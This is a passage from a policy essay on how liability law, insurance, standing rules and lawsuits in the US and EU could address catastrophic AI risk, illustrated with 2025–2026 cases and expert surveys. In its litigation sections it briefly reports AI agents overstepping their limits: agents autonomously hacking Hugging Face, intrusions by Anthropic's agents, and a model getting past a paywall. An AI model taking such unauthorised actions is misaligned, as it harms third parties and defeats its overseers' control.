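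OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. According to the complaint, staff who read the chats thought the threat was credible and recommended telling the authorities, but managers decided that it did not meet the company's threshold. OpenAI closed the account, and the shooter opened another. Altman later apologised for not alerting the police. *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tom's Hardware, 2026), the source of this account, reports that OpenAI had not yet answered the complaint and might argue that California is the wrong place to hear it.

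On 21 October, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of the similar cases over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. It argued that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field (2026), in *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

These arguments matter for catastrophic risk because a terrorist who gets help from a model is also a third party committing a crime, so a developer whose model explained how to make a nerve agent could use the same defense. Courts usually hold that a stranger's crime breaks the chain of responsibility if it was unforeseeable. Frontier developers would have trouble claiming that a chemical attack was unforeseeable, since their own safety frameworks discuss chemical weapons. But legislatures and courts have sometimes protected gun makers from liability for foreseeable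 crimes, and they might do the same for AI developers.

A win for British Columbia could make developers report customers who seem to be planning an attack, whether on a school or a city. But it could also discourage developers from looking closely, because the most damaging evidence against OpenAI came from its own reviewers. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of this effect and suggest that legislatures require companies to investigate and document risks, or impose strict liability, under which a company gains less by not knowing about them.

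### Europe's new directive and the one it dropped

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026, makes clear that software counts as a product. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness.

The directive also makes proof easier. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) identifies the imbalance of evidence between companies and claimants as one of the main reasons people harmed by AI go uncompensated.

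Some of the new rules would help victims after a disaster. Countries can no longer cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from one defect, as the old directive allowed. If a product was defective, the manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a criminal also contributed to the damage. But a manufacturer can usually avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, and this defence could be strong in cases without precedent.

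Hugging Face could not have used this directive, but a separate AI Liability Directive, proposed in 2022, might have helped it. The draft would have let companies as well as individuals bring fault-based claims, and let courts presume that a company's breach of duty had caused what its AI system did. The European Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025. This probably matters only modestly for catastrophic risk, since the draft would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems, not frontier models as such.

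### A company that cannot pay

Even if claimants can prove everything, a court can take no more than a company owns, so the company treats any larger loss as if it were equal to its assets. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 and called it the judgment-proof problem.

Take a developer with $50 billion and a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. A precaution would halve the chance to 0.05%.

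- Society gains 0.05% of $1 trillion, which is $500 million.
- The developer gains 0.05% of $50 billion, which is $25 million.

Under strict liability, the developer will spend at most $25 million on the precaution, even though it is worth almost 20 times that much.

Negligence does a little better than strict liability, even though it is the more lenient rule. A developer that takes the precaution isn't negligent and owes nothing even if the disaster happens, so the precaution removes its entire 0.1% chance of losing $50 billion. Avoiding that risk is worth $50 million, and the developer would spend up to that much. This incentive depends on the court knowing what care was reasonable. If the precaution costs $200 million, leaving it out is negligent under Hand's formula, but the developer will still leave it out because its expected loss is only $50 million.

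| Developer's assets | Most it would spend under strict liability | Most it would spend under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| $50 billion | $25 million | $50 million |
| $850 billion | $425 million | $500 million |

The last row uses investors' valuation of OpenAI this year, and suggests that the richest developers would have nearly the right incentive even for a $1 trillion loss. Under negligence, the figure stops at $500 million because a court would not consider a more expensive precaution necessary. The problem also starts only at losses well above SB 53's threshold for a catastrophe. A large developer could pay for $1 billion of damage, or for 50 deaths at the roughly $13 million per life that US transport officials use. At the same value per life, a million deaths would come to $13 trillion, more than any company has.

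However, a company's valuation is a poor guide to what victims would get, because it can collapse. Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In October 2026 the company filed for bankruptcy, citing legal troubles among other problems. CNA's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to sell some assets for $20 million* (2026) reports that the company estimated its assets and its debts at between $50 million and $100 million each. The families had also sued Google, and a rich partner like that can matter a great deal to victims. A frontier start-up without one could be nearly worthless by the time a court ruled against it.

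### Disasters without a court or a culprit

Even if a developer could pay, liability works only if there is a functioning court and a claimant who knows whom to sue. If AI caused human extinction or the collapse of a government, there would be neither, so the threat of a lawsuit gives developers no additional reason to avoid such an outcome. Judges also sometimes limit a defendant's liability for a very large loss because they consider the full bill unfair.

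Causation is hard to prove at every scale, but chatbot cases have an advantage over most because the chats survive. In October 2026 the parents of Wan Bowen, who had epilepsy, sued OpenAI over her death. They allege that ChatGPT wrote her a schedule for coming off her medicine, and a post-mortem test found little of it in her blood, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper* (2026). No court has ruled, but her parents can offer the conversation as evidence.

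The family of someone killed in a chemical attack might not know that the attacker had used AI. If the attacker had run a downloaded model at home, there might be no record of which model it was. Even Hugging Face could not tell whose model had attacked it. If claimants could trace the developer only half the time, the $25 million in the example would fall to $12.5 million.

Liability can also favour developers that underestimate a danger, because they expect fewer lawsuits and go ahead while better-informed rivals hold back. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want certain precautions to be compulsory for every developer of sufficiently powerful models, whatever it thinks of its own risks.

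### Making small accidents pay for large risks

Companies may be unable to pay for a catastrophe, so Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed that courts charge them for the risk earlier, when the same kind of danger causes a smaller accident. Courts would add punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to cover the catastrophe that might have happened.

Suppose that releasing a model carries a 1% chance of a $100 million accident and a separate 0.01% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could pay only $50 billion of the larger loss, leaving $950 billion unrecoverable. At a 0.01% chance, the expected unrecoverable loss is $95 million. To make the developer bear it, a court would respond to the smaller accident by setting punitive damages at $95 million divided by 1%, or $9.5 billion, which the developer can afford.

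If the smaller accident had only a 0.1% chance of happening, the award would have to be $95 billion, more than the developer has. Weil's method therefore works best when small accidents are much more common than catastrophes.

It also matters which precaution the developer chooses. The table compares three possible precautions, using the figures above.

| Effect of the precaution | Gain to society | Gain to developer if the award is always $9.5 billion | Gain to developer if the court recalculates the award |
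|---|---|---|---|
| Halves both risks | $50.5 million | $50.5 million | $50.5 million |
| Halves only the small accident | $0.5 million | $48 million | $0.5 million |
| Halves only the catastrophe | $50 million | $2.5 million | $50 million |

With a fixed award, the developer would pay up to $48 million for a precaution that does almost nothing for society, and very little for one that halves the chance of catastrophe. The developer has the right incentives for all three precautions only if the court recalculates the award from the risks that remained. Weil recognizes this problem and would award more where the precautions against the injury would also have reduced the catastrophic risk.

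Few of the present cases fit that description. The Hugging Face attack does, because better isolation and monitoring would have prevented it and would also help contain a more dangerous model. However, Hugging Face has not sued. British Columbia's claim fits in part, since noticing and reporting violent users could stop some larger attacks. The Garcia and Raine cases fit poorly. In response to such cases, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots, a change that would not hinder an adult planning an attack.

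Anthropic's copyright case is unsuitable for punitive damages aimed at catastrophic risk. In July 2026 a court approved a $1.5 billion settlement between the company and authors whose books it had copied from pirate sources. *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (Sher Tremonte, 2026) explains that an earlier ruling had found that training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic could have avoided the settlement by buying the books, so adding punitive damages to a case like this would make AI companies more careful about how they acquire books rather than about catastrophic risk.

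Awards of this size would also be hard to sustain under American law. States generally allow punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil's proposal would require removing that condition. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards above nine times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 95 times the compensation. In 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for harm to people outside the case. But in 1993 it upheld an award of more than 500 times the compensation, partly because of the harm the defendant's plan could have done, so a court might accept a large multiple for a real near miss.

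The $9.5 billion estimate could also be off by a factor of 12, which is typical for an estimate with five uncertain steps. An error that size would turn it into either $800 million or $114 billion, and the higher figure would bankrupt a developer with $50 billion in assets. Smaller awards for clear near misses, on a scale set by statute, would be less exact but more likely to survive an appeal.

### What insurers will cover

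Legislatures could instead require developers to carry liability insurance, as most countries do with drivers. Victims could then collect from the insurer as well as the developer. Careful companies would also pay lower premiums every year, which would give them a more immediate reason to be careful than the threat of a distant lawsuit.

If the developer in the example had to buy $100 billion of insurance, victims could collect $150 billion, and halving the risk would be worth $75 million to the developer instead of $25 million. The incentive grows this much only if the insurer can see the precaution and cuts the premium for it. If the insurer charges every developer the same premium, a developer would have less reason to prevent any accident that its policy covered in full.

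Full coverage is not feasible because it would require a $950 billion policy. The world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, have roughly $700 billion in total capital to cover all their risks, including hurricanes and earthquakes. Insurance would not address extinction risk either, because an insurer that will never have to pay a claim has no reason to charge for the risk.

Insurers have been moving away from AI risks. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for injury and damage arising from generative AI. Since 2023 Lloyd's of London has required its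 cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function.

Insurers sell some specialist cover for AI. Tran reports that major insurers are piloting policies for chatbot mistakes, where the victim and the loss are easy to identify. These present harms produce claims data that insurers can use to set prices. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though other sources gave a much lower figure. Even $300 million would cover only 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss.

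Insurers have no such data for catastrophes. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that nobody even has a full list of the events whose probabilities insurers would need. It suggests borrowing from terrorism insurance, where the US government asks insurers every year to estimate their losses from a hypothetical attack. In one recent exercise, a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning. For AI, the paper suggests that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of underwriters price them, so that neither could adjust its work to suit the other. This would give insurers better scenarios to price, but the probabilities would still be judgements.

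The terrorism scheme depends on public money too. Insurers began to exclude terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001, so Congress required them to offer coverage and agreed to pay most of any very large loss. Payments by insurers and the government together are capped at $100 billion a year. Tran questions whether taxpayers should back a private technology in this way. A government that did so for AI would have a strong reason to inspect AI companies, but it would also relieve them of part of the cost of their own risks.

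### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power had the same problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build reactors without protection from ruinous claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limited their liability in return for compulsory insurance. The Act now works in three layers.

1. Each operator buys about $500 million of private insurance for each site.
2. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country contributes, up to about $166 million per reactor. With some 95 reactors, this brings the total to about $16 billion.
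3. Beyond that the operators owe nothing more, and Congress decides whether to provide further compensation.

For a serious accident, operators also give up some of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid out about $70 million without needing the second layer. Kierans and colleagues add that operators stay liable for damage by outsiders if they neglected security. A similar rule for AI would defeat much of OpenAI's argument about criminals in Florida. (One of the paper's authors works at Hugging Face, though it came out a year before the attack.)

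Kierans and colleagues suggest capping AI developers' liability in return for federal certification. The cap is the worst part of the precedent to copy. If the developer in the example could never owe more than $16 billion, halving the risk would be worth $8 million to it instead of $25 million. The cap also isn't tied to the damage an accident can do. The Japanese government expects the 2011 Fukushima disaster to cost well over $100 billion.

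The shared second layer of nuclear insurance is a more promising model for AI. Because each operator pays for the others' accidents, operators have a reason to watch one another, and after Three Mile Island the industry set up its own body to inspect plants. Frontier AI developers are few enough to do the same. But ten developers paying $10 billion each would raise only $100 billion. Developers also compete with one another, which electricity companies mostly did not, so they would find it far harder to let rivals inspect their models.

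Price-Anderson has also always operated alongside safety regulation. An operator needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to run a reactor, and the commission can shut one down. An AI law that copied the insurance and the liability cap but not the licensing would remove part of a developer's incentive to take care without adding regulation to compensate.

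## Private lawsuits when no particular person has been harmed

Compensation and insurance depend on someone being harmed and then making a claim. A lawsuit before a catastrophe would be far more useful, but courts usually hear cases only from people who have already lost something or are about to.

### A harm with a victim

Individual rights work well against many present harms. The EU's ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. The Brussels Times (2026) reports that companies may not sell such systems in the EU, that nobody may use them there, and that violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

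Suppose a student finds that a classmate has used a "nudify" app on her holiday photos. She knows what happened, the image is evidence, and an order against the app's maker would do some good. According to the European Commission, she or an organisation can complain to the authorities or go to court. The authorities can also act without a complaint. On the ban's first day, the Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta how they were keeping such apps from spreading.

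A job applicant rejected by a biased CV tool can also point to a loss, the job she did not get, though she may need a lawyer and some statistics to make her case. Nobody can point to a comparable loss from a chemical attack that has not happened.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha distinguishes three kinds of harm in *Beyond the Individual* (2021). If face-recognition software misidentifies a Black man and the police arrest him, he suffers an individual harm. Other Black people, whom the software is also more likely to misidentify, share a collective harm, roughly the sum of many individual ones. A societal harm damages an interest that everybody has, such as living in a country where the police treat people equally, so it also affects people whom the software always recognises correctly.

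Smuha argues that laws built on individual rights deal badly with societal harm. People may not know about the harm, each person's share may be too small to sue over, and it may affect everyone about equally. She looks to environmental law for remedies, such as giving the public rights to get information and challenge decisions in court.

Catastrophic risk moves from one of Smuha's categories to another once the harm occurs. Before a chemical attack, there is only a risk that the whole population shares. Afterward there would be thousands of individual harms, and any surviving relatives of the victims could sue.

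Suppose a model adds a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 Americans. That is an expected ten deaths a year, worth about $130 million at $13 million per life. Spread over 340 million people, it gives each person an extra 1-in-34-million chance of dying each year, worth about 38 cents. No one is going to sue over 38 cents, although a company that poisoned ten people every year would soon face ten lawsuits.

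### The American rule on standing

A claimant in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury of their own, actual or imminent, that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The leading modern case, *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), began when a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car. The credit agency TransUnion had flagged his name as a possible match with a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers after comparing only first and last names.

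Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses had standing to claim damages for the false alerts. No business had seen the other 6,332 people's alerts during the period in question, and the majority compared those alerts to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a drawer.

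The majority accepted that a risk of future harm can justify an order to prevent it, if the risk is substantial and imminent. This is difficult to show for a catastrophe. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court held that lawyers and journalists who feared government surveillance could not sue, because the surveillance they feared depended on a chain of events. An estimate of the risk of a chemical attack also depends on a chain of events.

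Courts have sometimes let a group sue over a small risk to each member if it has many members. In 2006 a federal appeals court let the Natural Resources Defense Council challenge a rule on an ozone-destroying pesticide, because two to four of its nearly half a million members would probably get skin cancer as a result. Two years later the same court dismissed the consumer group Public Citizen's challenge to a safety standard for tyre-pressure monitors, because the group had not shown that its members faced a substantially higher risk. In the invented chemical attack, a group would need 34 million members to expect one death among them each year.

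A campaign group also cannot easily gain standing to sue in federal court by spending money on a problem. The Supreme Court rejected that basis for standing in 2024, in a suit by doctors' groups over the rules for an abortion pill. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later ruled that the Sierra Club and three other non-profits had no standing to challenge the government's removal of environmental web tools that they had used in their advocacy.

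Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI* (2025) summarises a case in which an AI safety advocate met the same obstacle. Hunt asked a federal court to keep OpenAI's products out of Hawaii until the company adopted safety measures. The court found that Hunt lacked standing but allowed amended versions of four of the five claims.

### How a charity can sue in California

*TransUnion* does not bind state courts, and California's are more open to lawsuits by organisations. Under the state's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), private claimants must show that they lost money or property because of a practice, but in 2023 the California Supreme Court decided that an organisation's staff time can count. The California Medical Association had spent 200 to 250 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals, which the court held was enough. The resources used must serve a mission the organisation already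 had and be separate from the cost of the lawsuit.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, used this route to sue OpenAI on 29 September 2026. LASST does not claim that it was hacked, as California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026) reports. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not. LASST's claimed loss is "dozens of hours" of staff time spent briefing regulators, campaigners and the public about the attack, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

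LASST alleges that OpenAI broke California's computer-crime law. That law lets the owner or lessee of the computer sue, and LASST is neither. But the UCL's ban on unlawful practices lets a claimant sue over a breach of another law.

OpenAI could argue that its agents acted by themselves. A California law in force since January 2026 bars a company from using this defence when its AI is alleged to have caused "a harm to the plaintiff". The law may not help LASST much, because the agents harmed Hugging Face, while LASST's own loss came from its decision to hold briefings. LASST must also show that OpenAI acted knowingly, and barring this defence does not prove that. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

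LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly accessing other people's computers without permission, whether directly or through agents. It also wants changes to what it calls unsafe development practices, according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*. Those changes would matter more, because OpenAI says it never wanted the July attack and could sincerely promise not to do it on purpose.

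### The lawsuit to freeze frontier development

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in a state court in San Francisco. The plaintiffs are Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, the child-safety group Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Their lawyers include LASST's founder and the law firm that worked with LASST on its own case.

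The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* relies heavily on the defendants' own statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Two days before the lawsuit, Anthropic warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. The non-profits bringing the suit also list recent incidents, including a false report to the Philadelphia police and an AI model that got past a paywall to reach vote counts in Georgia.

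This is a clever answer to the objection that any probability of an AI disaster is invented, because the companies would have to explain why their own numbers are wrong. But Amodei's 25% was about the future of AI in general. It is not an estimate of what Anthropic's next model will do, and it is even less informative about Google's.

The non-profits mainly allege that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating three California public policies. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) lists these policies as the safe development of frontier AI, the prevention of public nuisances and the protection of computers from unauthorised access. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they challenge include AI systems improving themselves and any attempt to build superintelligence.

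The UCL may be essential to the nuisance claim, because a private claimant in California can sue directly over a public nuisance only if it has caused them a special injury, meaning one different in kind from the general public's. Everyone shares the risk of extinction, so it is very unlikely to count as a special injury.

EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) describes the two orders that the non-profits want. One would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best on the day of the lawsuit. The other would stop the companies from letting AI systems independently carry out or direct research into more capable ones. The plaintiffs argue in their press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, that California law lets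 them ask for these orders without waiting for a mass-casualty event.

Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny found no formal response from any defendant and no ruling as of 13 November.

According to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, the non-profits say they had to divert resources from planned work because of the threat from each company's models. A judge will probably ask what each defendant did to cause the spending. This is easiest to answer for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents have attacked real organisations. The judge may also ask whether the new work served each non-profit's existing mission, which could be hard to show for one that normally protects children online.

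24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, a Bulgarian report based on Politico's coverage, mentions another kind of loss. The non-profits argue that AI hacking forces companies and individuals to spend more on computer security. A hospital with an invoice for extra security bought after an AI hacking incident might be a better claimant than any campaign group.

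The freeze itself is the weakest part of the case, for several reasons.

- SB 53 is a poor source for a ban. The California legislature passed it knowing that companies would keep building more powerful models, and chose to require frameworks and reports. California judges can also decline to make orders under the UCL that would have them set complex economic policy.
- "More capable" is hard to apply. A new model might write better code and be worse at chemistry, or be slightly better at everything and much easier to control. The order could keep a safer model from replacing a more dangerous one.
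- The order would bind only the defendants. DeepSeek and other Chinese developers could carry on.
- A private claimant that wants an order before trial normally has to post a bond, to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. If a freeze cost each of the five companies $5 billion (an invented figure), full security would be $25 billion. Public officials are exempt from this rule.

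The order against AI systems directing their own research is narrower and easier to defend. A judge could ask whether a person approved each experiment and would not have to decide which of two models is more capable.

People with a financial loss can sue more easily, whether they want AI development to speed up or slow down. In September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, which they say hurts paying customers (Tanaka 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*). They may fail to prove that the agreement exists, but they can at least show the court what they pay each month.

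### What climate cases offer

European courts have let associations sue over a danger that everyone shares. Dutch law allows a foundation to sue to protect other people's interests, and the environmental group Urgenda used this rule to sue the Dutch government. In 2015 a court ordered the country to cut its greenhouse-gas emissions to at least 25% below 1990 levels by 2020. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. It ruled that a danger can be real and immediate even if it is decades away, and that a government must act if there is a sufficiently genuine possibility of such a danger.

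In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on a case brought by KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women, a group especially likely to die in heatwaves. The court rejected the claims of four women who had also applied as individuals, because none had shown that she herself was in severe enough danger. But it accepted the association's claim and ruled that Switzerland had done too little. An American federal court would probably take the opposite approach, since it usually requires an association to have an injured member before it hears the case.

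For AI, an association could argue that a government that does nothing about frontier models is failing to protect its residents' lives. The principle fits well, but AI has no numbers comparable to those in the Dutch case. Climate scientists could tell the court roughly how much warming each tonne of emissions causes, and the 25% figure came from a range that governments had discussed for years.

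In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeals court overturned the target in 2024, partly because climate science did not establish what percentage should apply to a single company. In the United States, a federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that climate change had injured a group of young plaintiffs, but dismissed their case because it thought a judge could not order the national plan they wanted.

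### Other people who can act

Several other routes do not need a victim. The table compares them with a private case under the UCL.

| Who acts | Own loss needed? | What they can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-profit under the UCL | Yes, but staff time can count | A court order | Hard to link the loss to a company |
| Attorney general | No | A court order and penalties | Must choose to act |
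| Approved consumer body in the EU | No | A court order, or redress for consumers | Covers only consumers' interests |
| Anyone who complains to a regulator | No | Perhaps an investigation | The regulator may do nothing |
| Whistleblower | No | Perhaps an investigation | Only insiders know enough |

Public officials are already asking for some of what the non-profits want. Claims Journal reports that Florida asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and that the request was still pending in November. The eight states that sued in October want to stop OpenAI from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure that the models share human values. California's own suit avoids the problem of standing.

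An EU directive on representative actions lets approved bodies, such as consumer associations, ask a court to stop breaches of certain laws, including the AI Act. The breach must harm, or be capable of harming, consumers' collective interests, but the association need not prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was careless. Data-protection law lets non-profits act for a wider group than consumers. Batt and Dinçer (2025), in *November 2025 Tech Litigation Roundup*, report that Worker Info Exchange was preparing a collective action against Uber over its use of AI to set drivers' pay.

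A consumer association could probably use the directive against a chatbot that misleads its users, and perhaps against a model that a company sells without the required safety tests. It would have more trouble with an attack like the one on Hugging Face, because the victim was a company and the attack came mainly from a prototype that consumers could not buy.

Complaining to a regulator is the cheapest option. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the AI Act can complain to a national authority, but only companies that build on a general-purpose model have a specific right under the Act to complain about it to the AI Office. Members of the public can still write to the office about a frontier model, though it has no duty to them to follow up.

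Whistleblowers can warn of a danger before an accident, and they often know more than a regulator. SB 53 protects some of them, and the EU's general whistleblower rules cover reports of AI Act breaches. But someone else has to act on their warnings.

### Should anyone be able to enforce SB 53?

California left the penalties under SB 53 to its Attorney General. Colorado made a similar choice in its law on algorithmic discrimination, which carries penalties of $20,000 per violation, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). In California, a private claimant might still seek a court order by basing a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. In 2013 the state's Supreme Court let customers base UCL claims on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed their right to sue under it. Nobody has yet tested the argument on SB 53.

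The case for private enforcement is that officials have limited time and their own political priorities. Texas and Illinois passed laws on biometric data, such as face scans, at about the same time, but only Illinois let individuals sue. They did not have to prove any loss beyond the violation itself, and Facebook agreed to pay them $650 million. In 2022 a group of non-profits used the same law to make Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, stop selling its database to most private companies across the United States. Texas left enforcement to its attorney general, who did not bring a first case until 2022, thirteen years after the law passed.

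But that first Texas case ended in a $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, more than twice what the company paid in Illinois. Meanwhile, potential damages under the Illinois law had grown absurdly large. In 2023 the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe $17 billion for scanning its employees' fingerprints, and legislators reduced the damages the law allowed the next year.

In the Illinois cases, it was at least possible to identify whose face a company had scanned. Almost nobody would qualify to sue under SB 53 unless California dropped the requirement of a personal loss, as it did in 1986 for Proposition 65, its law on warnings about toxic chemicals. Under that law, anyone can sue in the public interest after giving officials 60 days to take over the case, and keeps a quarter of the penalties. The law has pushed manufacturers to remove some toxic ingredients, but it has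 also produced thousands of legal notices a year and warning labels on so many things that people ignore them. In 2018 a judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about cancer, and the state later exempted coffee.

A flood of lawsuits like that is less likely with frontier developers, because there are so few of them. A more realistic danger is that companies would make vaguer promises in their safety frameworks. Claimants could also demand internal documents, some of which would describe a model's weaknesses in enough detail to help an attacker. And with so few developers, a single well-staffed public office could watch them all, which weakens the case for private enforcers.

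A limited right would avoid most of these problems. After giving the Attorney General 60 days to act, any Californian could ask a court to make a developer do what SB 53 plainly requires, such as publishing its framework. Claimants who won would recover their legal costs, but no damages or share of the penalties. They could easily enforce the duty to publish, but they could not tell whether a developer had submitted its confidential summary of internal-use risk unless the state published a list of the companies that had.

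## Indirect effects on regulators, companies and politics

A law on biased hiring or data leaks could lower catastrophic risk indirectly, because governments hire staff and give them powers to enforce it, and companies start keeping records to comply. Such a law could also raise the risk if it takes up the time of people who would otherwise work on safety, or persuades the public that the problem has been dealt with. Most evidence on these effects is expert opinion, document counts and single cases.

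### Staff, powers and records

Legal powers seem to carry over best from present harms to catastrophic risk. A regulator that can demand a company's files on copyright can often demand its files on safety, and in August the European Commission used the same power to ask about both. Regulators may also get faster with practice. Italy's Garante took ten days to halt ChatGPT in 2023 but only two to block DeepSeek in 2025, though DeepSeek's claim that European law did not apply to it probably made the second decision easier.

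Technical skill carries over less well. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in China, compares how prepared 24 countries are for frontier AI, using public information up to the end of August. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in testing models and checking compliance. At most seven had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the comparison relies on public documents, it may count offices that exist mainly on paper, so the real gap could be wider. Even the Commission's AI Office, which has unusually strong powers, had only 36 people in its evaluation unit.

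Good records help investigators whatever the reason for keeping them. Anthropic found its three intrusions because it still had about 141,000 old test logs to search, but there is no sign that a present-harm law made it keep them. The law had required data-protection assessments since 2018, but this had not made them routine at OpenAI, which began drafting its assessment of ChatGPT only after release.

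### What experts think of the tools

In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts whether 27 measures would effectively reduce four risks: harmful bias, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The experts therefore judged the same measures against both a present harm and a catastrophic one. Each range in the table shows the lowest and highest levels of expert agreement across the four risks.

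| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessment before release | 70–86% |
| Outside audit of the model before release | 62–87% |
| Outside check of how the developer tests | 63–83% |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% |
| Danger thresholds, set by outsiders, that force a halt | 51–78% |

These are opinions about tools that mostly did not exist yet, and nobody measured an effect. The survey also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it. New York's bias-audit law met only the first of these conditions.

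The tools in the survey were also stronger than the ones in force. Its version of incident reporting, for example, included near misses, which SB 53 leaves out. The ratings are high partly because Uuk and colleagues looked for measures that experts had already recommended for similar risks. Only about six of the 76 experts worked in industry, and the first three authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for strict rules. So the survey is decent evidence that specialists see no conflict between tools for bias and tools for weapons, but weak evidence about how much either would achieve.

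In a larger survey in late 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could see one another's reasoning and revise their answers. On average, they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at 21.5% with no new precautions and 12% with "pragmatic mitigations". A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years.

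That is a large reduction, but Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations only as practical and cost-effective efforts, so one expert may have imagined audits and another a licensing system. The absolute numbers also look too high. Even with mitigations, the average estimate was above 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content. Perhaps the experts were thinking of the part of the definition that covers damage to society, which is much vaguer than a death toll.

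### Which risks governments write about

The common criticism that governments have neglected catastrophic risk in favour of familiar harms is only partly true of the US federal government. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) covers 684 federal documents on AI from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. It counts how many mention each risk, and how many of those set out specific measures against it, usually in at least a paragraph.

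| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18% | 40 |
| Weapons, cyberattacks and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
| Discrimination | 87 | 13% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
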